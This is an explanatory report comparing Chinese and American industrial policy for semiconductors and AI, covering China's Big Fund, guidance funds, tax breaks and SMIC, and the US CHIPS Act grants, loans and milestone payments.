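# Industrial policy for AI and semiconductors in China and the United States

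## What is industrial policy, and why apply it to chips and AI?

Industrial policy is government action meant to change which industries a country has, or how strong they are. Over the past decade or so, China and the United States have both aimed a good deal of it at semiconductors, the chips inside every digital device, and at artificial intelligence, which runs on the most advanced chips. The Chinese state works through five-year plans, state investment funds, cheap credit and local governments. The American government uses temporary funding from Congress, tax credits and, since 2025, shareholdings in companies, alongside very large private investment. Commentators often call the Chinese system patient and the American one erratic.

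*The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2024) defines industrial policy as government action that promotes one activity over another, though governments seldom say which activity they are passing over. A tax credit for chip factories counts, but a lower tax rate for all companies does not. Ideology is a poor guide to who uses industrial policy. Ronald Reagan, who called government the problem, protected American steel, cars and motorcycles from imports.

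### The instruments

The main tools differ in who pays and when.

| Instrument | What the government does | Who bears the cost, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Pays part of the cost of a project | Taxpayers, as the money goes out, often in instalments tied to construction milestones |
| Tax credit | Takes a share of a firm's investment off its tax bill; a refundable credit pays cash if the firm owes too little tax | The treasury, through lost revenue, once the firm has invested |
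| Cheap loan or loan guarantee | Lends below the market rate, or promises to repay the lender if the firm cannot | The state or its banks, through lost interest each year and through defaults that may come much later |
| Equity stake | Buys shares in a firm | Taxpayers, at the start; they get the money back if the firm does well |
| Procurement | Buys the product, sometimes earlier or at a higher price than private customers would | The purchasing agency, on delivery |
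| Cheap land or power | Sells below the market price | Usually a local government or utility, through lost income over many years |
| Tariff | Taxes imports | Importers, at the border, and then their customers |
| Export controls | Forbids or licenses the sale of certain goods abroad | Exporters at home, through lost sales, and the buyers they can no longer serve |

The first six are public support because they cost the state something, even if the cost never appears in a budget. Cheap loans and share purchases are the hardest to measure, because an analyst has to guess what terms a private lender or investor would have offered.

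The costs of tariffs and export controls are easy to overlook because neither needs a spending programme. Bown and Wang (2024) report in *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy* that after Washington put a 25% tariff on Chinese chips in 2018, the volume of those imports fell by roughly half in three years. American buyers could not find enough replacements elsewhere, which added to the chip shortage of 2021. Export controls also put American chipmakers' sales at risk, because Intel, Broadcom and Nvidia each made roughly 30% of their chip sales in China.

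### How a chip gets made, and what AI needs from it

Chipmaking starts with design. Engineers lay out billions of tiny switches, called transistors, using specialised software, mostly from the American companies Cadence and Synopsys and Germany's Siemens EDA. They also reuse ready-made blocks of circuitry from firms such as Britain's Arm. Design needs little physical capital, yet it accounts for about half of the value added in the chip supply chain, according to an annex to the OECD's *Promoting the Growth of the Semiconductor Ecosystem in the Philippines*.

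A factory called a fab then builds the circuit on a wafer, a disc of pure silicon. Machines lay down a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it (lithography), etch away what the pattern leaves exposed, and implant traces of other elements to change how the silicon conducts. They repeat these steps for each layer. Five companies dominate the supply of these machines: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA-Tencor in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and ASML in the Netherlands. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the newest processes require.

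The chip industry names its manufacturing processes in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer and denser ones, although below about 14 the numbers reflect marketing as much as measurement. Leading-edge chips are made with the newest processes, while mature chips are made with older ones and are still used in cars, appliances and weapons. Some companies, such as Intel, both design and make chips. Others, such as Nvidia, only design them and use a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms. The largest foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, and China's best known is SMIC.

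Memory chips, which store data, are a separate business. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all DRAM, the working memory of computers. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, a form of DRAM made of stacked chips that feed data to the processor quickly. Packaging is the last stage of chipmaking, in which workers and machines cut up the wafer, test the pieces and encase them. It takes more labour than the other stages and moved to Asia early. The American firm Fairchild opened a packaging plant in Hong Kong in the 1960s.

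AI relies on the most demanding part of this chain. Developers create a model, the software behind a chatbot or coding assistant, by running vast numbers of calculations on thousands of AI processors. The processors sit in data centres, buildings full of servers that need a large and steady supply of electricity, and every later use of the model takes more computing. The best AI processors are made with processes labelled 5 nanometres or below, which require ASML's ultraviolet machines. Chips make up more than half of the capital cost of an AI data centre, according to *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (LaRocca, 2026). LaRocca directs market research at the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body. A government that wants a strong AI industry therefore has to think about chips, buildings, power stations and models together.

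The United States is strong in the early stages of the chip supply chain and weak in the later ones. It has 51% of world chip design, 68% of design software and reusable circuitry and 47% of chipmaking equipment, but only 3% of packaging, according to industry data in Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated exposing bottlenecks* (2025). Its share of world fabrication capacity fell from around 37% in 1990 to about 10% in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). That figure, the one American politicians quote most, is based on where factories are located, so a Taiwanese fab that makes Nvidia processors counts toward Taiwan's share. Nvidia's sales of those processors count toward the revenue share of companies headquartered in the United States, which reached 53.4% of the world total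 in 2025, the highest since 1984, LaRocca reports.

China's position is nearly the reverse. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, estimates that China held about 24% of fabrication capacity and 30% of packaging capacity in 2022. Some of that capacity belongs to foreign firms. Yole Group's *Status of the Semiconductor Foundry Industry 2026* estimates that China has more than 26% of foundry capacity but only about 6% of the revenue of companies that sell chips.

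The kind of chip a country can make matters as much as its total capacity. According to the OECD's *The chip landscape*, with data to September 2025, China leads in mature logic chips, with capacity for 4.23 million wafers a month against Taiwan's 2.48 million. (Logic chips process data.) In advanced logic, Taiwan leads with 1.55 million, followed by the United States with 0.84 million and China with 0.39 million. The advanced figure makes China look slightly stronger than it is, because the OECD counts everything below 20 nanometres as advanced, and the leading edge is far ahead of that. South Korea has the most memory capacity, followed by China.

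### The case for stepping in, and the case against

Economists usually begin the case for industrial policy with spillovers, which are benefits that the investing firm cannot charge for. Engineers take their know-how with them when they change jobs, and suppliers who solve a problem for one customer sell the solution to others. A firm that considers only its own profit therefore invests less than would be best for the country. Investment also has to be coordinated. A fab needs suppliers and trained workers nearby, but neither will come until there are fabs to work for, so a government can try to bring them all in at once.

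Learning by doing is the argument for industrial policy most specific to chips. Irwin and Klenow, whose work Bown and Wang cite, found that the unit cost of DRAM between 1974 and 1992 fell by 20% each time a producer's cumulative output doubled. After three doublings, when a producer has made eight times as many chips, its cost per chip is about half what it was (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). A newcomer competing with that producer loses money until it has made enough chips to catch up, and public money can cover its losses until then.

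On its own, this is a weak argument for a subsidy. If the learning stays inside the firm, its owners can pay for the early losses and keep the later profits. The case for public money requires either that the learning spreads to other firms or that investors are unwilling to wait for the profits. In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) studied these spillovers using foundry data from 2004 to 2019. They estimated a learning rate of around 22% and found that much of the learning crosses borders, probably through shared customers, suppliers and technology deals. This benefits the world but makes a subsidy less attractive to the government paying for it, because part of the benefit goes to foreign competitors. It also means that money cannot replace access to other people's knowledge. Goldberg and colleagues found no country other than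 the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology.

Chipmaking also requires large, risky investments. A leading-edge fab costs more than $20 billion, and its owner cannot convert it to another use if demand is weaker than expected. According to the OECD, a fab for power chips cannot switch to advanced processors or memory, and 96% of the 48 advanced logic fabs in its database make nothing else. Mature fabs have more room to switch among older types of chips. The industry also goes through booms and busts. In the 1980s, Japanese chipmakers belonged to business groups that included a large bank, which gave them the patient finance to keep building through downturns when American firms could not.

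Security has been the most persuasive argument for politicians. TSMC made 92% of the world's chips below 10 nanometres, by an estimate from 2021, and Samsung in South Korea made the other 8%. An earthquake or a blockade around Taiwan would hurt whole economies, but a company choosing a supplier has no reason to consider that wider harm. During the 2021 shortage, car plants in the United States and Germany stopped because they lacked cheap, mature chips. But making chips at home does not guarantee a safe supply. One cause of that shortage was a winter storm in Texas, which cut the power to three companies' fabs around Austin.

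The case for industrial policy faces two old and serious objections. Officials may not know enough to choose well, and firms will lobby to be chosen. Juhász and colleagues accept both as practical problems but call the theoretical case strong. China's campaign to make its own ballpoint-pen tips, which Kennedy (2026) describes in *The Power of Innovation*, is a small example of the first problem. Beijing gave producers over $20 million after the premier complained about imports in 2015. A state steelmaker announced success two years later, but imports were still growing in 2023. Juhász and colleagues reply that governments need not pick only winners, provided they can stop supporting losers. The US Department of Energy backed both Tesla and Solyndra, a solar firm that collapsed. In their view, the department's mistake with Solyndra was to continue its support long after the firm's prospects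 had gone.

Industrial policy also draws money and workers away from other uses, as the Bush Center's *The Do's and Don'ts of industrial policy* stresses. Economists call it misallocation when that money and those workers end up in firms that use them less productively than others would. Public money may also pay companies for what they would have done anyway, which is hard to judge in the case of American chip subsidies. Several companies started building before they had received any grant, and the Congressional Research Service cites a 2026 working paper that dates the industry's extra hiring to June 2021, when the Senate passed an early version of the subsidy bill. The timing alone doesn't show whether the firms were responding to the promise of money or would have built regardless.

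Newer research on industrial policy is more favorable than older research. Juhász and colleagues conclude that, in the cases economists have studied carefully, industrial policy typically moved resources in the intended direction, often with large long-term effects. But they add that a policy can move resources as intended without being worth its cost. For example, a state can succeed in building up its steel industry when the market failure was in medicines.

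Long lead times complicate the calculation further. A fab can take five years or more from planning to production, Varadarajan and colleagues write. In the 2010s the average build took 918 days in the United States, 675 in China and 642 in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *US chip fab construction is among the slowest in the world*. Part of the American delay comes from permits, which a 2017 White House report, cited in CSET's *No Permits No Fabs*, described as slow and unpredictable. The fabs that Washington is now subsidising have expected completion dates from November 2024 to October 2033, and learning by doing starts only once production does. A company deciding today therefore has to guess what governments will be doing in the mid-2030s, and it will discount any support that the next election might remove. A government able to commit for fifteen years could ease that doubt, but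 it could also keep supporting a failure for that long.

### Two histories

China has wanted its own chip industry since the 1960s. From the 1980s it sought technology from foreign partners, mostly without success. Goldberg and colleagues, drawing on work by John Minnich, think the home market was then too small to give Beijing much bargaining power. A 2006 national plan made "indigenous innovation" the aim of technology policy. In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for the chip industry, and the central government set up a chip investment fund known as the Big Fund. Made in China 2025, issued a year later, named ten technologies and set market-share targets for Chinese firms at home and abroad, which alarmed other governments. Kennedy notes that the targets were in an appendix and that the plan aimed to move China up within international supply chains, not replace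 them. Self-reliance became an explicit goal only in the Five-Year Plan for 2021 to 2025, after Washington had imposed restrictions on the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei.

The United States began supporting its chip industry earlier than China did, but with more interruptions. In the early 1960s its military and space programmes bought about half of the country's integrated circuits, and the military made its contractors share what they learned. That support mattered less as private demand grew. Japanese competition brought the government back in the 1980s. Japan agreed in 1986 to limit its chip exports, and from 1988 the Defense Department gave $100 million a year for five years to Sematech, a research consortium of 14 American chip firms, which received mixed reviews. In the 1990s the United States joined other countries in cutting tariffs on technology goods to zero, and chip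 fabrication continued to move to Asia. Rivalry with China later led to tariffs in 2018 and controls on sales to Huawei in 2019. Congress authorised subsidies for chip factories in the defence act for fiscal 2021, but did not fund them until the CHIPS Act of August 2022. *Subsidising the Chokepoint* (Martín Espejo, 2026) finds that 33% of American subsidy measures covered advanced or dual-use technology between 2009 and 2016, compared with 85% of China's. The American share was 76% for 2020 to 2022.

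## How does China pay for its chip industry?

Chinese chip companies get public support from state-owned investment funds, state-owned banks, the tax authorities and the cities where their factories stand. No single agency controls all of these, but they follow a common list of priorities that the central government renews every five years. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026), a study for the American research institute RAND, describes the state as increasingly acting like an investor. Because government revenue is stagnant, Beijing would rather steer loans and share purchases than hand out cash. In May 2025, a vice minister of science and technology called this a shift from a "fiscal mindset" to a "financial mindset".

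### From the plan to the factory

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026, sets priorities for 2026 to 2030. In it, the leadership promises "extraordinary measures" for a few core technologies. The list starts with chips and includes machine tools, high-end instruments and basic software (quoted in Chen [陈], *How Can the 30 Trillion Yuan Target Be Met?*, 2026).

That passage is too general to guide spending, so ministries turn it into plans for single industries. On 15 September 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, published one for electronics manufacturing, which includes phones, computers, servers and chips. By 2030 they want the sector's larger firms, those with sales of at least 20 million yuan ($3 million) a year, to have combined revenue of more than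 30 trillion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China releases 5-year development plan for electronic information manufacturing sector* (2026). They also want research spending to reach 3.5% of revenue.

The revenue target is easier to meet than it sounds. *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026), from the Communist Party-run newspaper Global Times, puts the required increase at about 10 trillion yuan in five years. That is a little over 8% a year, and revenue grew 18.5% in the first half of 2026. The chip task, which the ministries placed first among 17, is harder. They want Chinese firms to refine their mature processes, advance the leading-edge ones, and make better processors, memory, packaging, equipment, materials and design software. State media reported no numerical target for this task.

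The ministry intends to carry out the plan through policy coordination, cooperation between industry and finance, and monitoring, according to People's Daily Online's (人民网) *Two Ministries Issue Electronics Manufacturing Plan* (2026). It will also plan capacity segment by segment and warn early of gluts, according to Zhou, Tang and Li's (周, 唐 and 李, 2026) Xinhua report, *How Will Electronics Manufacturing Leap Ahead?* The plan is mostly a signal from which officials who run funds, banks and cities learn which projects they can defend to their superiors, and companies learn how to describe themselves when they ask for money. DiPippo and colleagues think this rewards political positioning alongside commercial performance, and sometimes ahead of it.

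The signal is also fairly old news by the time it arrives. A shorter plan for the same industry, covering 2025 and 2026 and available in English as CSET's *Action Plan for the Stable Growth of the Electronic Information Manufacturing Industry*, already had officials pressing for more import substitution in chips. Cities also set goals without waiting for the ministries. Shanghai's city government (上海市人民政府) published its *15th Five-Year Plan for New Industrialisation* (2026) in July, seven weeks before the electronics plan appeared. It wants chips to become one of the city's trillion-yuan industries, concentrated in Zhangjiang, Lingang and Jiading. It also gives each district its own specialities, such as chips, biomedicine and AI in Pudong, and smart sensors and electric cars in Jiading.

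Fujian's provincial government (福建省人民政府) reports in its *15th Five-Year Plan for Emerging and Future Industries* (2026) that it has already set up government funds on a scale of 100 billion yuan. Within Fujian, Xiamen's city government (厦门市人民政府) offers chip firms help with design software, reusable circuit designs, trial production and equipment under its *Measures to Promote the Integrated Circuit Industry* (2026).

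Some of the money reaches companies through city grants. When engineers finish a chip design, they send it to a foundry for a first trial run, which can be a young firm's largest bill. In its 2026 programme, Shenzhen's Development and Reform Commission (深圳市发展和改革委员会) repays 30% of the direct cost. For first full runs at 28 nanometres or below, it repays up to 10 million yuan a year per applicant, so the grant covers less than 30% once costs pass about 33 million yuan. If several designers share a wafer, the limit is 3 million yuan. Applicants must finish the run and satisfy a panel of experts before the city repays them, which protects the city but means firms must find the cash first. Shenzhen also gives matching money to companies that hold chip projects from the national planning agency.

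### The Big Fund

Grants of this size help chip designers but do little for a fab that costs billions of dollars. The central state funds fabs by buying shares in them. Since 2014 it has done this through the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, which has raised money in three phases.

| Phase | Year | Capital | Planned life | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
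| One | 2014 | 139 billion yuan | 10 years | Chip factories above all |
| Two | 2019 | 204 billion yuan | 10 years | Factories, with more for equipment and materials |
| Three | 2024 | 344 billion yuan | 15 years | Equipment and design |

The three phases of China's national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, total roughly 690 billion yuan, half of it from 2024. DiPippo and colleagues put the 2019 phase at about 200 billion.

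Very little of this is private money. The first phase's shareholders included the Finance Ministry, an arm of the state-owned China Development Bank, and China Tobacco, the state cigarette monopoly. The Finance Ministry was again the largest investor in the third phase, with about 17%. The six biggest state-owned commercial banks together put in 114 billion yuan, a third of the total. Their contribution doesn't count as government spending, although the government controls the banks and would have to deal with the consequences if the investments went badly.

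The third phase began by setting up two sub-funds at the end of 2024, of about 93 billion and 71 billion yuan, whose own managers choose the companies to invest in. This adds another layer between the Finance Ministry and the machines and factories it pays for, so outsiders have more trouble tracing what the money has bought.

The state can sell its shares and reinvest the proceeds. The fund's first phase reported a 125% return on its investments between 2014 and 2019, according to research by Wei, Ang and Jia that DiPippo and colleagues cite. However, those investments were in listed firms, whose share prices partly reflect the state's known support for the sector. Investigators began corruption probes into the fund in 2022, which a later section discusses.

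### How a government guidance fund works

The Big Fund is the best-known government guidance fund, a type of fund that the state seeds to attract other money and steer it to chosen industries. China had fewer than 100 of these funds in 2014 and more than 2,100 by 2024, most of them local.

Suppose a city wants a chip-packaging industry. It puts 2 billion yuan into a new fund, lists the kinds of company it wants, and appoints a professional manager. The manager recruits co-investors, such as state-owned companies, banks' investment arms and private firms. If they contribute 6 billion yuan, the city has directed 8 billion with 2 billion of its own. The manager buys minority stakes in companies and runs the fund day to day, while the city judges the results. DiPippo and colleagues report that officials give strategic goals at least as much weight as financial returns.

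In practice, the co-investors often don't invest. Of 1,849 guidance funds that Wei, Ang and Jia examined, only 26% had reached their target size by 2021, and only about a third had made any investments. Total commitments passed 13 trillion yuan by 2025, but only about half of that money had gone into companies. Headlines about Chinese chip and technology funds usually report the amount committed rather than the amount invested.

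Local funds' contracts also require them to invest within their own jurisdiction. Jiangsu province, for example, wrote this rule into its fund regulations in 2022. The rule is reasonable for a city, which wants the jobs and future taxes. But the best packaging company in China is probably somewhere else, so a fund manager either backs a weaker local firm or persuades a good one to open a local branch. Poorer provinces may have no suitable firm at all. Cities have ended up paying for the same kinds of fab, a misallocation that worries economists.

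The fund gets its money back by selling its shares, ideally after the company lists on a stock exchange. For better protection, more than half of local funds added a clause that obliges a start-up to buy back the fund's shares if it misses a revenue or listing target. The imaginary city fund, for example, might pay 100 million yuan for a stake in a start-up that promises to list within five years. The fund sells at a profit if the company succeeds, but a company that lists late has to find 100 million yuan to buy back the stake just when it is short of money. DiPippo and colleagues call such deals disguised loans, which seems right because the fund keeps an owner's gains but passes the main risk back to the founder.

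Local funds also have short time limits. A typical one lasts six or seven years, while many companies in fields such as chips need 12 to 15. Local officials have little reason to press for longer terms, because their superiors judge them on short-term performance. This seriously weakens the idea that Chinese state money is patient, although the central state has repeatedly topped up the Big Fund.

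In January 2025 the State Council issued guidelines telling officials not to judge a fund by one project or one year's losses. Under the guidelines, managers who invested carefully and still lost money may be excused. Shanghai had already moved in this direction in 2024, when it created a 10 billion yuan fund for future industries with a 15-year horizon. In January 2026 four central bodies added trial rules with lists of what funds should and shouldn't buy, compulsory registration, and a yearly review of where the money goes. A fund with a poor review can lose management fees or government capital.

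The two sets of rules encourage somewhat different behavior. A manager who is officially forgiven for losses may take more risks, but one who is checked against a list every year has good reason to buy what everyone else is buying. In *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy*, a study by the research firm Rhodium Group for the US Chamber of Commerce, Boullenois, Black and Caruso (2026) expect tighter central control to prolong the impact of industrial policy but make the economy somewhat less efficient. The Chamber represents American companies that compete with Chinese ones, but DiPippo and colleagues also describe growing central supervision, and think it is too early to tell whether capital is going to better uses.

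### Tax holidays, cheap loans, listings and land

Tax breaks are the most predictable part of the system, because they go to any firm that meets the definition, while a fund chooses companies one by one. Under a 2020 State Council policy, a company making chips at 28 nanometres or below pays no corporate income tax for ten years, provided it is set to operate for at least 15. At 65 nanometres or below, it pays no tax for five years and half the standard rate for the next five. Both tax breaks start in the company's first profitable year. This is valuable because a new fab can lose money for years, and a tax break that began on opening day could expire before the firm owed any tax.

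A second tax break reaches firms earlier. From 2023, chip companies could deduct 220 yuan from their taxable profit for every 100 yuan they spent on research. At China's standard tax rate of 25%, that saves them 55 yuan, compared with 25 yuan for an ordinary business expense. A firm with no profit still saves nothing right away, but it can carry its losses forward to deduct from later profits.

Bank credit is a much larger pool of money than anything described so far. In August 2025 Chinese companies had about 183 trillion yuan in bank loans, compared with 33.5 trillion in bonds and 12 trillion in share capital raised on the markets. The state owns the big banks, and regulators have set quotas requiring them to increase manufacturing loans by double-digit percentages.

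The People's Bank of China, the central bank, also uses relending to encourage commercial banks to lend. After a commercial bank makes an approved type of loan, the central bank lends it part of the amount at a low rate. That share was 60% in a 2021 program for green projects. In 2024 the central bank opened a similar 500 billion yuan facility for technology firms and equipment upgrades. Commercial banks still choose the borrowers and normally bear the loss if a borrower fails, so they prefer established companies.

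The OECD estimates the value of cheap credit by comparing the interest firms pay with what a similar borrower would pay on the market. DiPippo and colleagues report its estimate that below-market borrowing was worth more than 2% of Chinese firms' revenue in 2023, a higher share than in any other region surveyed. Such borrowing was also by far the largest form of support the OECD measured for those firms. The average gap in interest rates across the whole sample, Chinese and foreign, was 3.2 percentage points that year. A company with 10 billion yuan of debt at that discount would save 320 million yuan a year. The OECD's estimate covers many industries besides chips and depends on the choice of comparison, but it explains why counting only grants greatly understates Chinese subsidies.

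Cheap loans suit investment in equipment better than long-term research. A chipmaker can borrow to buy machines for a mature process because it knows roughly what the chips will sell for, but it makes little sense to borrow for ten years of research that may fail. DiPippo and colleagues find that Chinese credit works best for adding capacity and modernising equipment, which is consistent with the country's lead in mature chips.

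Companies need shareholders to fund riskier work, and Beijing has made them easier to find. In 2019 the Shanghai exchange opened the STAR Market for companies that spend heavily on research. Unlike older Chinese boards, it accepts firms that have yet to make a profit. Companies had raised nearly 1.1 trillion yuan there by August 2025. The state gives up little revenue when a company lists, so this is barely public support in the strict sense, but it gives the guidance funds a place to sell their shares. When regulators tightened the conditions for listing in 2024, they made start-ups more likely to miss their listing targets and face the buy-back clauses.

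Discounted land and electricity are the oldest forms of local support. Local governments control the supply of land for building, and by area they sell most of it for industrial use. A city can sell a factory site at a discount and hope to recover the cost through taxes and jobs. Shanghai promises in its new plan to keep the supply of industrial land stable and to reuse under-used factory sites. A land discount helps a fab only once, but fabs run day and night, so cheaper electricity keeps lowering their costs for as long as they operate. The central government has been trying to limit special deals on both because cities were using them to outbid one another. One of the main aims of the new Five-Year Plan is a "unified national market" with the same rules in every province.

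The state also supports the industry as a customer. Under rules in force since January 2026, officials comparing bids for government contracts deduct 20% from the price of domestic products, so they treat a Chinese bid of 100 yuan as 80. State-owned companies must consider newly developed Chinese equipment on equal terms with established products, and an insurance scheme covers part of the risk of being the first user. Early customers may help a maker of chip equipment more than a grant would, because its machines improve mainly through use in working factories.

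### One company: SMIC

SMIC, China's largest foundry, has had nearly every kind of support. Its largest state shareholder has long been Datang, a telecoms-equipment group owned by the central government. It raised about 53 billion yuan by selling shares on the STAR Market in 2020. It also makes chips at 28 nanometres and below, the range that qualifies for the ten-year tax holiday.

SMIC's Beijing plant shows how state equity pays for a fab. In 2013 SMIC set up a subsidiary there, Semiconductor Manufacturing North China, to make chips on 12-inch wafers, the large size that modern fabs use. SMIC kept 51% of the company. Five investors, including the Big Fund and investment companies with ties to the Beijing city government, came to hold the other 49%. SMIC ran the plant and chose its products, while the other investors supplied nearly half the share capital. Share capital carries no interest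 and has no repayment date, so it suits a factory that loses money in its early years.

In June 2026 SMIC bought out the plant's other investors, issuing 547 million new shares worth 40.6 billion yuan ($6 billion) in exchange for their 49% stake (Cao 2026, *South China Morning Post*). The deal was the largest merger or acquisition in the STAR Market's history and made the Big Fund SMIC's third-largest shareholder. It priced the new shares at about 74 yuan each and valued the whole plant at about 83 billion yuan.

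SMIC paid entirely in its own shares, so it kept its cash for new equipment. The Big Fund exchanged a stake in an unlisted subsidiary, which had few possible buyers, for shares that it can eventually sell on the stock market. This takes the fund most of the way to a financial exit, but the state has not withdrawn politically, because the fund now owns part of the whole company instead of part of one plant.

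SMIC's other shareholders bore the cost of the deal because their stake in the company shrank, though they now have a claim on all of the Beijing plant's profits. Whether the deal itself subsidized SMIC depends on whether 40.6 billion yuan was a fair price. The state's support came earlier, when the Big Fund and its partners invested in the plant on terms that few private investors would have accepted. As with any state share purchase, the value of that support is hard to estimate.

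### Patient capital from outside the budget

Chinese officials often complain that investors in technology want returns too quickly. Commenting on the September plan, Ao Li, deputy head of a state think tank for the telecoms industry, told Cui (崔, 2026), in *Electronics Manufacturing Plan Issued*, that national funds should draw private investors into young, small companies and long-term projects. The government calls such money "patient capital." In July 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published three commentaries in three days calling for more of it. Xu Siwei, who wrote them, chairs China Reform Holdings, a state holding company that had 980 billion yuan in assets in April 2025.

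Two new chip funds in the summer of 2026 took up the phrase. A group led by ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's main maker of DRAM, registered one in Shanghai with 3.91 billion yuan ($577 million). Cao (2026), in *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund*, gives the shares. A CXMT subsidiary has 30%, a Guangdong trust company 29.4%, a fund backed by Shanghai's state capital 20%, an Alibaba affiliate 10.2%, and the equipment maker AMEC 7.7%. (Alibaba owns the newspaper that carried the report.)

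The investors include CXMT, which makes memory, AMEC, which makes machines for chip factories, and Alibaba, which runs data centres full of memory chips. Companies like these can gain from a new supplier even if their shares in it never pay much, so they have a reason to wait that an ordinary venture investor lacks. Private and public money are also hard to separate here, because CXMT itself grew with investment from the city of Hefei.

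China Life, the country's largest life insurer and a state company, announced the other fund in July. Feng (2026), in *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation*, reports that it will hold 5 billion yuan ($737 million) and invest mainly in chip design firms and other companies with strong technology of their own. China Life is putting in 4.999 billion yuan, according to Li (2026), in *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy*. That leaves 1 million for its partner, a sister company, so the fund has drawn in hardly any outside money.

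Life insurers can invest for the long term because they collect premiums decades before they pay most claims. The two funds together amount to less than 3% of the Big Fund's third phase, so they matter mainly as a sign of where Beijing hopes to raise money next. China Life said in its stock-exchange filings that the investment fulfilled its responsibility to support national strategies. An insurer that invests for this reason may accept a lower return than its customers and shareholders would choose. If it does, they bear part of the cost of industrial policy, and that cost does not appear in the state budget. DiPippo and colleagues leave open whether spreading the cost this way makes the system more efficient or only adds unfunded obligations.

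## How does the United States pay for its chip industry?

American chipmakers get most of their public support under a single law, the CHIPS Act of August 2022, whereas Chinese chipmakers draw theirs from many funds, banks and city governments. The act lets the Commerce Department negotiate grants and loans with companies one at a time, using only the money Congress gave it. It also created an investment tax credit with no spending cap, which any company that builds a qualifying factory can claim, whatever officials think of the project. For a large fab, the credit is usually worth far more than the grant, although the grants have received more publicity.

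### The $50 billion fund

Congress put $50 billion into a new CHIPS for America Fund. It set aside $39 billion for plants that make chips, chipmaking equipment or materials, and $11 billion for research. It fixed the amounts for each year through fiscal 2026, which ended in September 2026, so Commerce, unlike most federal agencies, did not have to request the money annually.

Commerce could use up to $6 billion of the factory money to back as much as $75 billion in loans and loan guarantees. The loans can exceed the money set aside because federal budget rules count a loan at its expected cost to taxpayers, mainly from defaults and low interest, and not at its face value. By July 2026, Commerce had agreed to lend only $6.8 billion to three companies, about 9% of the maximum, according to *Semiconductors* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal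 spending for Congress. Cheap credit is the largest form of support that the OECD has measured for Chinese manufacturers, while American officials have preferred to pay part of the building cost outright.

### From application to payment

The award for TSMC's first fab in Phoenix, Arizona, is useful to follow because the Commerce Department certified the fab as complete in June 2025, before any other project.

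Commerce invited applications for chip factories in February 2023 and received 103, according to an earlier audit, GAO's *Semiconductors* (2025). Applicants had to identify likely customers, map their supply chains, disclose security risks and show how they would pay to keep the plant running. Foreign companies could apply if they built in the United States, but Commerce excluded firms with close ties to countries such as China. Officials gave the most weight to economic and national security. TSMC had a strong case on both, because in 2022 nobody was making leading-edge logic chips in the United States at commercial scale.

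To decide how much to offer, Commerce Department officials estimated what a project would earn without an award, counting the tax credit and any state or local help, and compared that with the least profit that would persuade the company to invest. If a company needed $5 billion in profit to build a fab but expected only $3 billion, the department would offer roughly $2 billion. Grants were generally meant to cover 5% to 15% of a project's capital cost, and grants and loans together no more than 35%.

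A company knows its prospects better than the officials do, and it gets a bigger award by understating them. Commerce therefore wrote profit-sharing clauses into the contracts for 27 of the first 40 projects. If profits pass a threshold, the company pays the government a share, typically about 22%. But Commerce put the thresholds well above the companies' projections and doesn't expect to collect. The clauses may discourage a company from greatly understating its expected profits, but they don't penalize a modest understatement.

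In April 2024 the Commerce Department announced nonbinding preliminary terms with TSMC. Officials then began due diligence, checking the company's finances, construction plans and security risks, sometimes with the help of outside consultants. They also looked at whether the parent company would support its American subsidiary. TSMC signed its final contract seven months later, for up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans, spread over three fabs. The first fab's share was $2.9 billion.

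Each contract has a schedule of milestones, such as finishing a building, installing machines or reaching a minimum output. The company pays its own bills first, and Commerce reimburses part of them after checking that the company has reached the milestone. Shenzhen reimburses its chip designers in much the same way. Each milestone has an expected date, which a company can miss without penalty, and a later due date, after which it loses the payment. The whole project also has a final deadline, and if the company misses it, Commerce can demand back money it has already paid.

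So far the companies have kept to their contracts. By April 2026 they had completed 24 milestones, all by the due date and about half by the earlier expected date. Another 125 were in progress, nine of them behind the expected date. These counts exclude Intel, for reasons that also distort the payment figures.

By April 2026 the Commerce Department had paid out $13.1 billion, or 42% of the $31.2 billion in grants it had awarded. Intel received $7.9 billion of the money paid out, mostly in August 2025, when the government took shares in Intel and dropped the company's remaining milestones (a later section covers the deal). Other companies had received about $5.2 billion of the $23.3 billion awarded to them, or 22%, which is a better guide to how quickly the milestone system releases money.

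### Who received the grants

According to the Congressional Research Service, the Commerce Department had awarded 19 companies up to $30.7 billion in grants and $5.5 billion in loans for 40 projects by the end of January 2025. The department announced 18 of the 19 final awards between the November 2024 presidential election and the January 2025 inauguration. About 59% of the grant money was for leading-edge logic chips, 20% for leading-edge memory, and 10% for less advanced chips.

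The table shows the awards in July 2025, after Commerce had added $275 million to Micron's.

| Company | Grants | Loans | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | $7.9 billion | None | Six in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon |
| TSMC | $6.6 billion | $5 billion | Three leading-edge fabs in Arizona |
| Micron | $6.4 billion | None | Five memory projects in Idaho, New York and Virginia |
| Samsung | $4.7 billion | None | Four in Texas |
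| Texas Instruments | $1.6 billion | None | Three in Texas and Utah |
| GlobalFoundries | $1.6 billion | None | Three in New York and Vermont |
| SK Hynix | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | Packaging of memory for AI, in Indiana |
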